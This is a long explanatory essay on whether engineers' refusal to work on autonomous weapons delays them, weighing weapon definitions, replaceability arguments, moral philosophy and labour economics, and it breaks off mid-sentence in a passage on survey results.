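# Does refusing to work on autonomous weapons slow them down when the technology is open and commercial?

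## What it means for a refusal to make a difference

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Much of its technology is also used in civilian products, such as cameras, autopilots, small computers and image-recognition software. Some researchers and companies refuse to help turn those products into weapons. Critics reply that somebody else will do the work.

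Suppose a customer asks an engineer at a traffic-camera software firm to adapt an object detector, a program that finds and labels things in an image, so that a small attack drone can recognise armoured vehicles. Anyone can download the detector for free. She would retrain it on aerial pictures of military vehicles, shrink it to run on a computer the size of a playing card, and connect its output to the drone's steering. If she declines, the detector stays online and the customer can ask another engineer. Whether her refusal changes anything depends on what she would have added and how soon someone else could add it.

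### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Her answer may depend on what the drone does with the detector's output. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's standing directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, even after the radio link fails. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous, provided the operator still decides what to attack.

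NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (October 2026) describes a test flight near Kyiv in which a pilot picks out a moving car on his monitor, the software locks on, and he lets go of the control stick while the drone flies itself to the car. The drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive because the pilot chose that car. If the same drone were sent to a stretch of road with orders to hit any tank it found there, it would be an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the road and the kind of target. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but a model of tank is only a class, and choosing a class does not amount to choosing a target.

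In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes this second arrangement as the usual one for autonomous weapons. The operator defines a target profile, and the machine searches its area for matching objects. This doesn't require advanced AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun, has searched for, tracked and fired on incoming missiles without operator input since 1980. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the American categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

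This is awkward for the engineer, because the detector does nearly the same job in both drones. In one it tracks the object the pilot marked, and in the other it marks objects itself and a few more lines of code pick one. The difference between them can be as small as a setting. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril that can carry out a whole mission on its own. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

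Governments disagree about how to classify a drone that could choose its own targets but whose users always choose for it. On 4 September 2026 a UN Group of Governmental Experts adopted, by consensus, a working description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by the operator. According to an automatic UN transcript of the session, the group's chair told delegates that the classification depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose of its design. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the military intends. The drone may therefore be autonomous under the UN description and semi-autonomous under the American definition. An engineer who has resolved only to avoid autonomous weapons still has to decide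 which definition to follow.

The experts did settle one point that matters to her. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, included a clause under which a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The chair kept to that reading in September, so a human chooses the target when the attackers have identified a formation themselves, but not when the machine picks targets within a category.

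No treaty determines whether she should work on autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to continue their work for another two years, but did not open negotiations on binding rules. The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as they do to any others. Within those laws and her own country's, she can choose whether to refuse.

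### The parts, and who makes them

Dual-use technology is made for civilian purposes but also serves military ones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, call many AI algorithms "innately dual-use", including those for facial recognition, navigation and robotics. Nobody designed the traffic-camera detector to recognize tanks, but its dual use is innate because any good vehicle detector can be retrained to recognize military vehicles.

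An armed autonomous drone needs six things. Perception combines a camera or other sensor with the detector that interprets its signal. Navigation and planning keep the aircraft stable, work out where it is and plot a path to the target. The airframe, with its motors, propellers and battery, carries the load. An onboard computer runs all the software in flight, since a radio link to a larger computer on the ground can fail or be jammed. The warhead does the damage. Integration and testing are the work of getting the other five to function together on a vibrating aircraft, in smoke and bad light, against an enemy who hides, and measuring how often they fail.

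Civilian industry supplies most of this list, though clearly not the warhead. The maker of the Ukrainian drone sold pet cameras before the war, and Russia's Lancet attack drone has carried an Nvidia computer module, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. Civilian industry can only partly supply integration and testing, because drone hobbyists and delivery firms know a good deal about flying cameras but nothing about hitting a vehicle whose crew is trying to avoid it. For that work the Ukrainian firm relies on hours of combat footage and on a team that flies test drones every day, and other developers can't get such a team from open-source releases.

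Buyers have also begun to favour ready-made software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 directs staff to consider existing, open-source and commercial software before developing anything new, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Under such a rule, the free detector is the default choice, and the customer is mainly short of engineers' labour.

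In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari observes that the UN wording, which refers to components "operating together", is looser than earlier drafts, which referred to functional integration. States might have to treat a networked sensor or a data-processing program as part of a weapon system merely because it could supply information for an attack. If they do, a firm that sells the sensor may have weapons work to refuse without realizing it.

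### Forms of refusal

Refusal means declining to do, sell, publish or license work because of its use in weapons. Different forms of refusal withhold very different things.

When an employee declines a project, her firm keeps nearly everything it had, including her colleagues and her earlier code. If she resigns, the firm also loses her experience and has to find and train a successor. A researcher who stops publishing withholds new methods from everyone, including hospitals and carmakers, but cannot withdraw papers and code that are already public. When a firm turns down a contract, the customer loses a whole team, along with its tools and testing practices.

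A firm may also sell its product with a use restriction, which is a contract term, policy term or trained behaviour that bars certain uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, insisted on such a term in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons (discussed in Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published on Schneier on Security). A use restriction is most effective when the seller runs the product on its own servers and can see or stop a use. Once a buyer has a copy, the restriction is a legal claim, and somebody has to notice a breach and then enforce it.

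Open letters and pledges have urged researchers away from this work since 2015, when AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In a 2018 pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a milder request, that universities and companies state publicly how much military work they will accept.

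### Four quantities

The counterfactual impact of a refusal is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened without it. An engineer therefore cannot claim to have stopped a drone just because she refused to build it, and her critics cannot call her refusal ineffective just because the drone eventually flew. What would have happened without the refusal cannot be observed, so any figure for the impact is an estimate.

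The replacement share is the fraction of the refused work that others end up doing. If they do 80 percent of it, the refusal has removed the remaining 20 percent. The share doesn't measure how much the weapon depends on that work. When nobody else does the work, the refusal may matter little if the work was a minor convenience, and a great deal if the weapon cannot fly without it.

The replacement delay is the time between the refusal and when others supply an equivalent. The refuser would also have needed time to do the work, so the customer's delay is the replacement delay minus that time. Even this may overstate the effect, because late software doesn't hold up the drones if they are still waiting for warheads when it arrives.

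A refusal can also affect the quality of the weapon or the care taken in building it, since the replacement may differ from the refuser in either. Quality means how well the weapon works, and care means what its builders do to keep it from hitting the wrong target. A customer may not notice when care is missing. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator. A contractor in a country with no such rule could leave that limit out and deliver a drone that flies just as well.

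The effect on what others do is the hardest of the four to estimate. Colleagues may follow the engineer's example, or a second firm may reconsider the contract. But a refusal could also, in principle, prompt a rival to seek the work, or lead an army that has lost a supplier to build its own software unit and depend less on civilian engineers.

The following case and its numbers are invented. An army wants a module that lets its drones find and attack armoured vehicles on their own. An engineer's firm could deliver it in four months using a free detector, but she refuses to work on it and the firm drops the job. The army spends two months finding another contractor. The new contractor's staff download the same detector, but they need five months to make it work because they have never put one on a drone. The module arrives in month seven instead of month four.

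The replacement share is 100 percent, so the refusal has removed no capability. The replacement delay is seven months, but the army would have waited four months anyway, so the refusal delays the module by three months. At 200 drones a month, 600 drones go out with a pilot steering them instead of the module choosing the targets.

Suppose also that the engineer would have tested her module thoroughly against tractors and lorries, and that it would have attacked the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of flights, while her replacement's module does so in 6 percent. At 200 flights a month, that is 4 wrong attacks a month with her module and 12 with the replacement's. Leaving aside pilots' own mistakes, the three-month delay prevents 12 wrong attacks, but the worse module then adds 8 a month. Six weeks after delivery, the added attacks equal the number prevented. From then on, unless somebody fixes the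 module, her refusal has led to more wrong attacks than her consent would have.

The fourth quantity could change the result again. If the first contractor the army approaches has heard about her refusal and also declines, and the search takes four months as a result, the army loses five months instead of three. How much that delay matters depends on what happens during it. It could matter a great deal in the middle of an offensive, but much less to diplomats who have just extended their deadline by two years.

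A refusal can have a real effect and still be unwelcome. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the firm behind the Ukrainian drone, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to use it in defence, "we've lost". To him, a three-month delay is harmful. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that weapons which spare an attacker's own soldiers will make wars easier to start, and they expect that danger to grow as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die in each war. On their view, the delay is a benefit. They would also have reason to doubt that the engineer's more accurate module was the better outcome, though many people who share her scruples would disagree with them about that.

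## The view that someone else will do the work

In the invented case, the army found a new contractor within two months and had its module by month seven. Critics of refusal think this is what normally happens. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, applied the idea to the whole arms industry. He said Britain could shut down its arms makers, but the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes the remark and rebuts it, arguing that whoever does a bad thing is responsible for it, no matter how many others were ready to do the same.

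Blair was talking about the supply of arms and his critic about blame. An engineer deciding whether to refuse has to think about both. Supply is the easier place to begin because it can be counted.

### The argument from competition for jobs

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) works out the argument in detail for people choosing a career. He starts with a job that does good. A graduate named Sophie works as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and saves ten lives a week. Such posts are competitive, so if she had turned hers down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who might have saved nine. Sophie's decision to take the job therefore results in only one more life saved a week, although she saves ten herself.

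MacAskill then does the same subtraction for jobs that do harm. Well-paid jobs in disreputable industries attract more applicants than there are posts, so if one applicant declines, another accepts, and most of the harm happens either way. By accepting, an applicant changes the total harm only by the difference between what she would do and what her replacement would do. A person who worries about the victims is unlikely to do more damage than a colleague who doesn't, and she may find ways to do less. If she also gives away much of her salary, which her replacement almost certainly would not, some people are better off and nobody is worse off. He concludes that she often has more altruistic reason to take the harmful-looking job than a harmless one that pays less.

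He counts the arms industry among "morally controversial" careers, along with petrochemicals and some kinds of financial trading. By this he means careers that typically face a strong objection that doesn't rest on consequences. He distinguishes them from "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker, which he does not defend.

MacAskill's examples are a petrochemical engineer and a trader who speculates on wheat, both of whom give generously to charity. For an engineer who doesn't plan to donate, his argument establishes only that accepting the job does no more harm than refusing it. But he adds, about the trader, that someone who would do less harm than her replacement has a reason to take the job even if it pays no better than a harmless one. This applies to the engineer whose module would have attacked the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of flights,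 compared with 6 percent for her replacement's.

### When the code is already public

MacAskill's argument depends on other applicants being available to take the job, but with open technology, nobody has to apply. Suppose the engineer wrote the traffic-camera detector herself and released it years ago. The army's contractor can download it without hiring anyone or raising wages to attract a substitute. For that part of the work, the replacement share is 100 percent and the replacement delay is zero. If she refused to write the next version, the contractor would keep using the old one or switch to somebody else's.

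This version of the argument is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on guessing whether other people would refuse. A job stays unfilled if every applicant has the same scruples, but once thousands of computers have a copy of the detector, nobody can withdraw it, even if everyone changes their mind.

This view applies only to the parts of the technology that are public, though. The second contractor in the invented case had the same free detector and still needed five months to get it working on a drone. An engineer who refuses to do that work is withholding something that isn't publicly available.

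However, public code makes her easier to replace in that remaining work, because people who could never have built a good detector can still fit a free one to a drone. How many of them would take the job, and at what wage, depends on the labour market.

### How many jobs a refusal leaves empty

One of MacAskill's premises suggests that refusers have some effect. He says controversial careers pay well because fewer people want them, so employers have to offer more. His argument also requires these careers to be so competitive that every vacancy is filled. Both can be true, since the extra pay may be what attracts the applicants. But in that case the people who stay away have already raised wages, and employers may respond by hiring fewer people.

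Economists have a standard way to estimate how much less. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for 80,000 Hours, the careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, uses it to estimate how many jobs one more willing worker adds to a field. The number lies between zero and one and depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers cut posts when the wage rises by one percent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work grows when the wage rises by one percent. The same calculation estimates how many jobs are lost when one person refuses to work in the field.

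Imagine that 10,000 people build targeting software and that 100 of them leave on principle. At the old wage, employers now want 100 more people than they can find, so they raise their offers. Each rise narrows the gap from both sides, because some employers drop a post that has become too expensive and some outsiders come in for the better pay. The wage stops rising when dropped posts and newcomers together account for all 100. How much of the gap each side closes depends on how strongly it responds to the wage. The share closed by dropping posts is the share of the refusers' labour that stays withdrawn:

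fraction that stays withdrawn = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Subtracting this from one gives the replacement share. The numbers in the two illustrations that follow are invented.

*Illustration A: a workforce that can move easily.* The demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 2. A one percent rise in the wage would lead employers to drop 50 of the 10,000 posts and bring in 200 newcomers, closing a gap of 250. The gap is only 100, so the wage rises by 0.4 percent. Employers drop 20 posts and newcomers fill 80, so 20 of every 100 refusers are not replaced.

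In Illustration B, the workforce is specialised. The demand elasticity is still 0.5, but the supply elasticity is 0.2. A one percent wage rise removes 50 posts and brings in only 20 people, so the wage has to rise by about 1.4 percent to close the same gap. Employers then cut about 71 posts, and newcomers fill about 29.

In illustration A, many people outside the arms industry can do the work and don't much mind doing it. An engineer who trains detectors for warehouses or cars would switch to weapons work for slightly better pay. In illustration B, the skill takes years to learn, or the people who have it are strongly attached to their current work, so a modest pay rise attracts few people.

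Both illustrations hold demand fixed, but demand matters as much as supply. An army in the middle of a war may want the software at almost any price. If its demand elasticity is 0.1, then 100 refusers leave about 5 jobs empty in the mobile workforce and about 33 in the specialised one. By this arithmetic, the more urgently a customer needs the software, the less labour refusal removes.

Nobody has good figures for weapons engineers, and the figures for nurses vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of how readily nurses respond to the wage at a particular hospital. One put the supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and the other, about twenty years later, put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the earlier range leaves between 12 and 28 jobs empty per 100 refusers, and the later estimate leaves 83. These numbers don't carry over to weapons engineers, because nurses choosing between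 hospitals are a poor guide to engineers choosing between industries. But the estimates differ so much that anyone who confidently gives a replacement share for an unstudied occupation is guessing.

The tasks involved still give some idea of how easily someone else could do the work. *The impact of labour demand shocks when occupational labour supplies are heterogeneous* (2025) uses German administrative records of job changes to estimate each occupation's supply elasticity, and checks the estimates against licensing rules and differences in tasks between jobs. Judged by its tasks, fitting a vision model onto a small computer looks close to a lot of civilian work, while making a guided weapon reliable against an enemy who hides and jams signals looks much further from it.

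The formula also has limits that matter for weapons. 80,000 Hours points out that if the number of posts is fixed and there are more qualified candidates than posts, one person more or less changes nothing. A government laboratory with a set headcount and many applicants would fit that description. If an employer hires everyone good enough and still has vacancies, the refuser's post stays empty and the fraction is close to one. When a single buyer dominates the market, as a defence ministry often does, one person's decision has a slightly larger effect than the formula implies. The formula counts jobs and treats all workers as equally able, so it does not measure differences in quality. It also takes the number of refusers as given, and only surveys of the people concerned can supply that number.

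### What 80,000 Hours took back

In its early days 80,000 Hours used a much blunter version of the argument. It sometimes suggested that a person need only compare herself with whoever would take the job instead, that her direct effect was typically near zero, and that this was a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. In 2015 it withdrew that version and apologised for not having done so sooner. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* keeps the basic point that a person's true effect is smaller than what she does directly, but drops the inference that the effect is therefore small.

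One reason is that when a candidate turns a job down, the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Employers also often report that hiring is hard and that their first choice is much better than their second, so a replacement may do the job less well. Even if the true effect of refusing is only half of the direct effect, it may be large because, in the article's words, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An engineer who learns that others will probably do 80 percent of the work she declines cannot conclude that her refusal is pointless until she knows how much harm the other 20 percent would have done.

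The remaining reason about hiring is that the engineer's replacement leaves a job of his own, which somebody else has to fill, and so on down a line. Todd (2012), another of the organisation's founders, had already called this the iteration effect in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* It can make her refusal do more good or less. If the army's new contractor hires a man who was building guidance software for a different weapon, her refusal has slowed that weapon down. If he was improving scanners for hospitals, the hospitals are partly worse off because she refused.

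*Impact above Replacement* (Grunewald, 2022) uses simulations to show how far this chain can mislead someone who looks only at the next candidate. Simulated people chose between two fields with equally talented workers, one of which had ten times as many people and jobs as the other. Because the fields differed only in size, a chooser who could see every knock-on effect picked the larger one about half the time (49 percent of 10,000 runs). A chooser who compared herself only with the next person in line picked it in 26 percent of runs.

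When a weapons engineer stays out of a crowded specialty, everyone ranked below her moves up one place, and someone gets in at the bottom who otherwise would not have. The specialty loses a good worker and gains a marginal one, even though the person who directly replaces her is nearly as good as she is. Her refusal may therefore weaken it more than the small gap between her and her nearest rival suggests, provided that most of these moves happen within weapons work. Grunewald's simulation assumes that employers rank everyone perfectly and fill every post at once, which real ones do not, and he is unsure how much the result should change anyone's decision.

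Because so much is uncertain, 80,000 Hours advises people to investigate their own case, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. The engineer could ask her customer the same question. The customer might say it would use the firm across town or drop the project, and she would learn more from either answer than from a general theory of the labour market.

### Whether a replacement excuses taking part

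If an equally good firm across town would take the work and could start tomorrow, then on the figures her refusal achieves nothing. Does that make it all right for her to accept?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known case on this question for a 1973 book. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* has an abridged text. In the case, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot take it because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a contemporary who has no scruples and will probably push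 the research harder.

A utilitarian, who judges an act by its overall results, would say that George should obviously accept, because his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams doubts that this could be the right answer. He argues that utilitarianism ignores the special responsibility people have for their own acts. If George takes the post, he is responsible for what follows in a way that he would not be if the zealous rival took it. Williams connects this with integrity, by which he means acting from the convictions that make up a person's life. Someone who will drop any conviction whenever another person's behaviour makes dropping it efficient has no such convictions left.

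80,000 Hours illustrates the same intuition with a hitman who is about to shoot somebody. It is still wrong to step in and shoot the victim first. The victim dies either way, but almost nobody thinks this excuses the person who fired. Butterflies and Wheels has a milder case, in which a group of young men come across an old man and one of them is determined that somebody in the group will rob him. If one of the others does it, it would be absurd to hold the robber blameless because the robbery would have happened anyway.

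Defenders of replaceability have an answer to these cases, and the most probing version of it predates MacAskill by decades. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (cited here in its 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) discusses a scientist who justifies taking a job developing chemical weapons by saying that somebody else would take it. Glover accepts that the excuse sounds terrible, and notes that a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen could use it equally well. But he thinks that anyone who cares about consequences has to take it seriously, and that several popular replies to it fail.

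One reply to this view is to ask "What if everyone did that?" Glover argues that this doesn't help. A fair description of the scientist's act must mention that a qualified rival is waiting, and if every scientist in that exact position accepted the job, the result would be no worse than if one did. He also finds lists of forbidden acts unconvincing, because they would have to be very long and he sees no principle for deciding what belongs on them.

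Glover is more hopeful about side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, whereas the rival who would otherwise get the job may not care whether his work is useful. A principled refusal may also shift colleagues' opinions a little, while candidates who fail to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to deceive everyone around him every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine such lying to one part of their lives. He also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others choose the same way, so the effect of a small act can grow.

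Williams considered some of the same side effects and thought them too weak to decide the case. George is an unknown young man with no public position, so hardly anybody would follow his example, and the other candidates have probably already made up their minds. Glover partly agrees. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, and accepts that the side effects might not be enough in such a case, so that the scientist should accept the argument and take the job. He adds, with some irony, that it might be better not to publicise this conclusion.

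Glover rejects refusal for its own sake, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. He objects that other people usually suffer the consequences of one person keeping his hands clean. He also suspects that because we admire the character of somebody who cannot bring himself to make chemical weapons, we assume he made the right decision, which is a separate judgement. The warning is fair, but it is less effective against Williams than it seems. Williams argues that feelings of revulsion express a person's sense of what he can live with, and that treating them as an unpleasant side effect to be weighed already takes the utilitarian's side.

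### Harms that many people cause together

George's laboratory has one vacancy, but a weapon usually has hundreds of contributors, and most of them can say that their own part was tiny. Glover has a good reply. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, and each plate holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when contributions add up, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if nobody could detect that fraction on its own. By this reasoning, an engineer who makes a detector a tenth of a percent more accurate, on a drone that flies thousands of times, can't excuse herself by saying the improvement was too small to matter.

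That reply works only when the contributions add up, so it doesn't apply to someone whose work another person would have done in full. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a different principle for such cases. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither man made any difference to the outcome. Since it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, Parfit claimed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

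Suppose two firms each deliver a working module to the same army, which needs only one. If attacks with it are wrongful, then on Parfit's principle neither firm can use the other's module as an excuse. The principle's implications are less clear when the replacement is only standing by. In Parfit's example the second gunman also fired, but an engineer's rival who has written no code may not have done anything together with her.

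Four years later, in a rough draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gave up the principle, saying that the mistake was his and that we need to consider only the effects of single acts. He still condemns the two gunmen in most versions of the story. If neither knew about the other, each did wrong because he was trying to kill. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong when he agreed, because his promise made the other man more likely to shoot. The verdict is doubtful only if there was no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire, and then it depends on why they fired.

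The draft also gives an argument for refusing. Suppose a harm will happen unless enough people hold back. One person who holds back alone changes nothing, but she also makes nothing worse, so if there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, she ought to do so. This reason to refuse doesn't depend on the value of avoiding personal involvement in the harm, and it holds even if the replacement share is nearly 100 percent. Parfit's one condition is that holding back alone must not make matters worse. If it does, whether she should refuse depends on how likely the others are to join her.

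George's case fails that condition because his zealous rival would speed up the research. The engineer's case also fails it if her replacement's module would hit three times as many tractors as hers. Where the replacement is about as good and about as careful, the condition holds, and the argument for refusing is stronger than it would seem from simply counting vacancies.

### Weapons engineers under just war theory

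Just war theory, the tradition of rules on when a state may go to war and how it may fight, is an older body of thought about taking part in violence that one did not start and cannot stop. Aaron Fichtelberg (2006), a scholar of criminal justice, applies it to civilian engineers in the arms industry, whose professional codes at the time contained nothing specific about weapons. He argues that these engineers bear what he calls second order responsibility. He models this on criminal law, in which someone who helps a criminal or joins a common plan bears guilt for a crime that another person commits.

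This comes up for an engineer when she chooses an employer. She can ask whether a firm sells to governments that start wars, even though she doesn't decide whether her own country goes to war. Fichtelberg compares her to a person who sells weapons to a street gang and shares responsibility for the violence without picking its targets. He admits that the answers will often be unclear and that there is no procedure for finding them.

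It also comes up in choosing what to design, where his rules are firmer. He holds that biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are wrong by nature because nobody could use them within the laws of war, and that designing them is wrong even if somebody else orders their use. Others, such as napalm and landmines, are "morally mixed", with a few legitimate uses and many illegitimate ones. An engineer who designs an ordinary weapon is not to blame if a soldier turns it on civilians. Designing equipment that also has peaceful uses breaches the rules when the designers know it will be used specifically or mainly for wrongful purposes.

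Under these rules, the traffic-camera engineer is innocent if she publishes a detector for traffic cameras, even if an army later downloads it. Retraining the detector on aerial pictures of armoured vehicles is weapons work, because she knows what it is for. Under the replaceability argument, there is no difference between the two acts. Whether the retraining is also wrong depends on the customer and the weapon. Fichtelberg does not discuss autonomous weapons, and few of them would automatically fall into his worst class. A drone that hunts for tanks over open ground with no civilians near is hard to call indiscriminate by nature. The same drone is much closer to the landmine if it flies over a farming district with a module that mistakes tractors for tanks.

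Fichtelberg's account does not depend on whether other engineers would do the work, just as a man charged as an accessory for driving a killer cannot defend himself by showing that someone else would have driven. An engineer who refuses for these reasons is therefore not predicting what her refusal will achieve, so later events cannot prove her wrong. His account also makes the duty selective. It gives her no reason to refuse work for a country that is defending itself lawfully with a weapon that can distinguish military targets from civilians, and an engineer in Kyiv might apply the same rules and conclude that she should take the job.

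### Where MacAskill and his critics part

MacAskill knew these objections and set out conditions under which he thinks they no longer apply. An objection based on harm no longer applies when none of the apparent victims is worse off than if the replacement had taken the job. He illustrates this with another of Williams's stories, in which a traveller named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one. If Jim declines, soldiers will shoot all twenty, including that one. MacAskill notes that even Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. When taking the job changes who suffers, MacAskill thinks the objection can still fail if the harm is a foreseen but unintended side effect. The worker must also either do less damage than her replacement or do some much greater good, as with a bombing raid on a munitions factory that shortens a war.

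Weapons fit these conditions badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the petrochemical engineer can say that her presence leaves no particular person worse off. Detectors trained by different engineers misidentify different vehicles, so some people would die because of a weapons engineer's detector who would have lived if someone else had trained it. She therefore has to rely on the condition about side effects. Mistaken attacks on tractors may count as side effects, but the module's purpose is to attack the crews of armoured vehicles. Whether those killings wrong anybody depends on which side is fighting and why, so she cannot apply MacAskill's test until she has settled Fichtelberg's question.

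MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, at first making mess kits and later ammunition, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill stresses that Schindler deliberately ran the factories worse than another manager would have. This is a sensible way to sabotage a shell factory, because it results in fewer shells, but deliberately bad work on targeting software may result in a drone that attacks the wrong people.

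The two camps disagree less about integrity than they seem to. MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, who has a deep commitment against chemical weapons, but denies that most people are in George's position. Many young graduates have no settled conviction against the industries that would hire them, so taking the job would not violate one. Others, he argues, have a conviction that rests on a mistake. A campaigner may loathe oil companies because the people who work there usually add to global warming. If she would add nothing by working at one, and could pay for climate projects out of her salary, she should take the job because of her deeper commitment to limiting warming. Friedrich Engels worked for years in a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

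The engineer can ask herself why she objects. If it is because the module will kill people who would otherwise live, then MacAskill is right that she must find out what her replacement would do, and she should change her mind if the replacement would do the same work, only worse. But if she objects to being the person who teaches a machine to choose whom to attack, her replacement's plans don't matter, and MacAskill has not shown that she is mistaken. MacAskill and Williams could agree that such a person may refuse. They have less to offer a colleague who feels no objection. As far as integrity goes, he is free to take the job, though Fichtelberg would still hold him to the rules on weapons and customers.

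## The view that refusal makes skilled people scarce

When someone refuses to work on an autonomous weapon, the customer will next try a colleague who has no objection. People who think refusal slows these weapons down believe that few such colleagues have the right skills, and that every refusal makes them harder to find.

Supporters of this view start from the same free detector as their opponents. The download contains no pictures of camouflaged vehicles, and it runs too slowly on a drone's small computer. Somebody has to collect the pictures, retrain the detector, shrink it, fly it, work out why it fails at dusk, and start again when the enemy changes its camouflage. Free code may even make such people scarcer, because every army that downloads a detector then wants someone who can fit it to a drone. It also helps less expert engineers, and which effect is larger probably depends on the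 task, since far more people could shrink a detector than have spent a year watching one fail over a battlefield.

When many skilled engineers refuse, an employer can offer more pay, hire weaker engineers or wait. A rich ministry will probably pay more, so the refusals may raise its spending without delaying its work. A start-up with a fixed budget has to accept a module that is either late or bad.

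The effect of each refusal depends on how many other people refuse. Suppose that 300 people in a country can do this work and that its weapons firms need 60 of them. If 100 refuse, the firms still have 200 to choose from and may not notice. If 240 refuse, the firms must hire everyone who is left, regardless of ability. Every refusal after that leaves a post empty until somebody trains a newcomer. The 241st refusal therefore seems to have a much larger effect than the first, but it would have had no effect without the previous 240.

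### Threatening to leave

Once an engineer has resigned over a contract, dropping it would not bring her back, so her employer has no reason to drop it on her account. A threat to resign does give the firm a reason, because it can still avoid losing her by giving up the contract.

Employees who don't work on the weapon can also threaten to quit, and this can sway a firm even when it could easily replace everyone on the project. Someone who runs the firm's advertising software has no skills the drone project needs, but the firm would still suffer if she left.

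A hypothetical example shows why the number of people who refuse matters. A contract brings a firm $12 million in profit, and each resignation costs it $300,000 in recruitment and lost work, so 40 resignations would cancel the profit. If 30 people threaten to resign, the firm does better to keep the contract and let them leave. If 50 do and the managers believe them, it does better to drop the contract. But managers know that not everyone who signs a letter will resign, and if they expect one signatory in four to do so, they will hold out until about 160 people have signed. If they also expect the contract to lead to others worth a further $48 million in profit, the break-even point rises to 200 resignations, or 800 signatures. If a slack job market also cuts the cost of each resignation to $100,000, it rises to 600 resignations.

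Below that point, those who resign lose their salaries and the contract goes ahead, so nobody wants to go first. A petition lets employees find out how many others feel the same way before anyone has to resign.

### What engineers say they would do

The figures that most favour this view come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Of the respondents, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6 percent for military logistics software. If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said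 they would speak out in the media or online.

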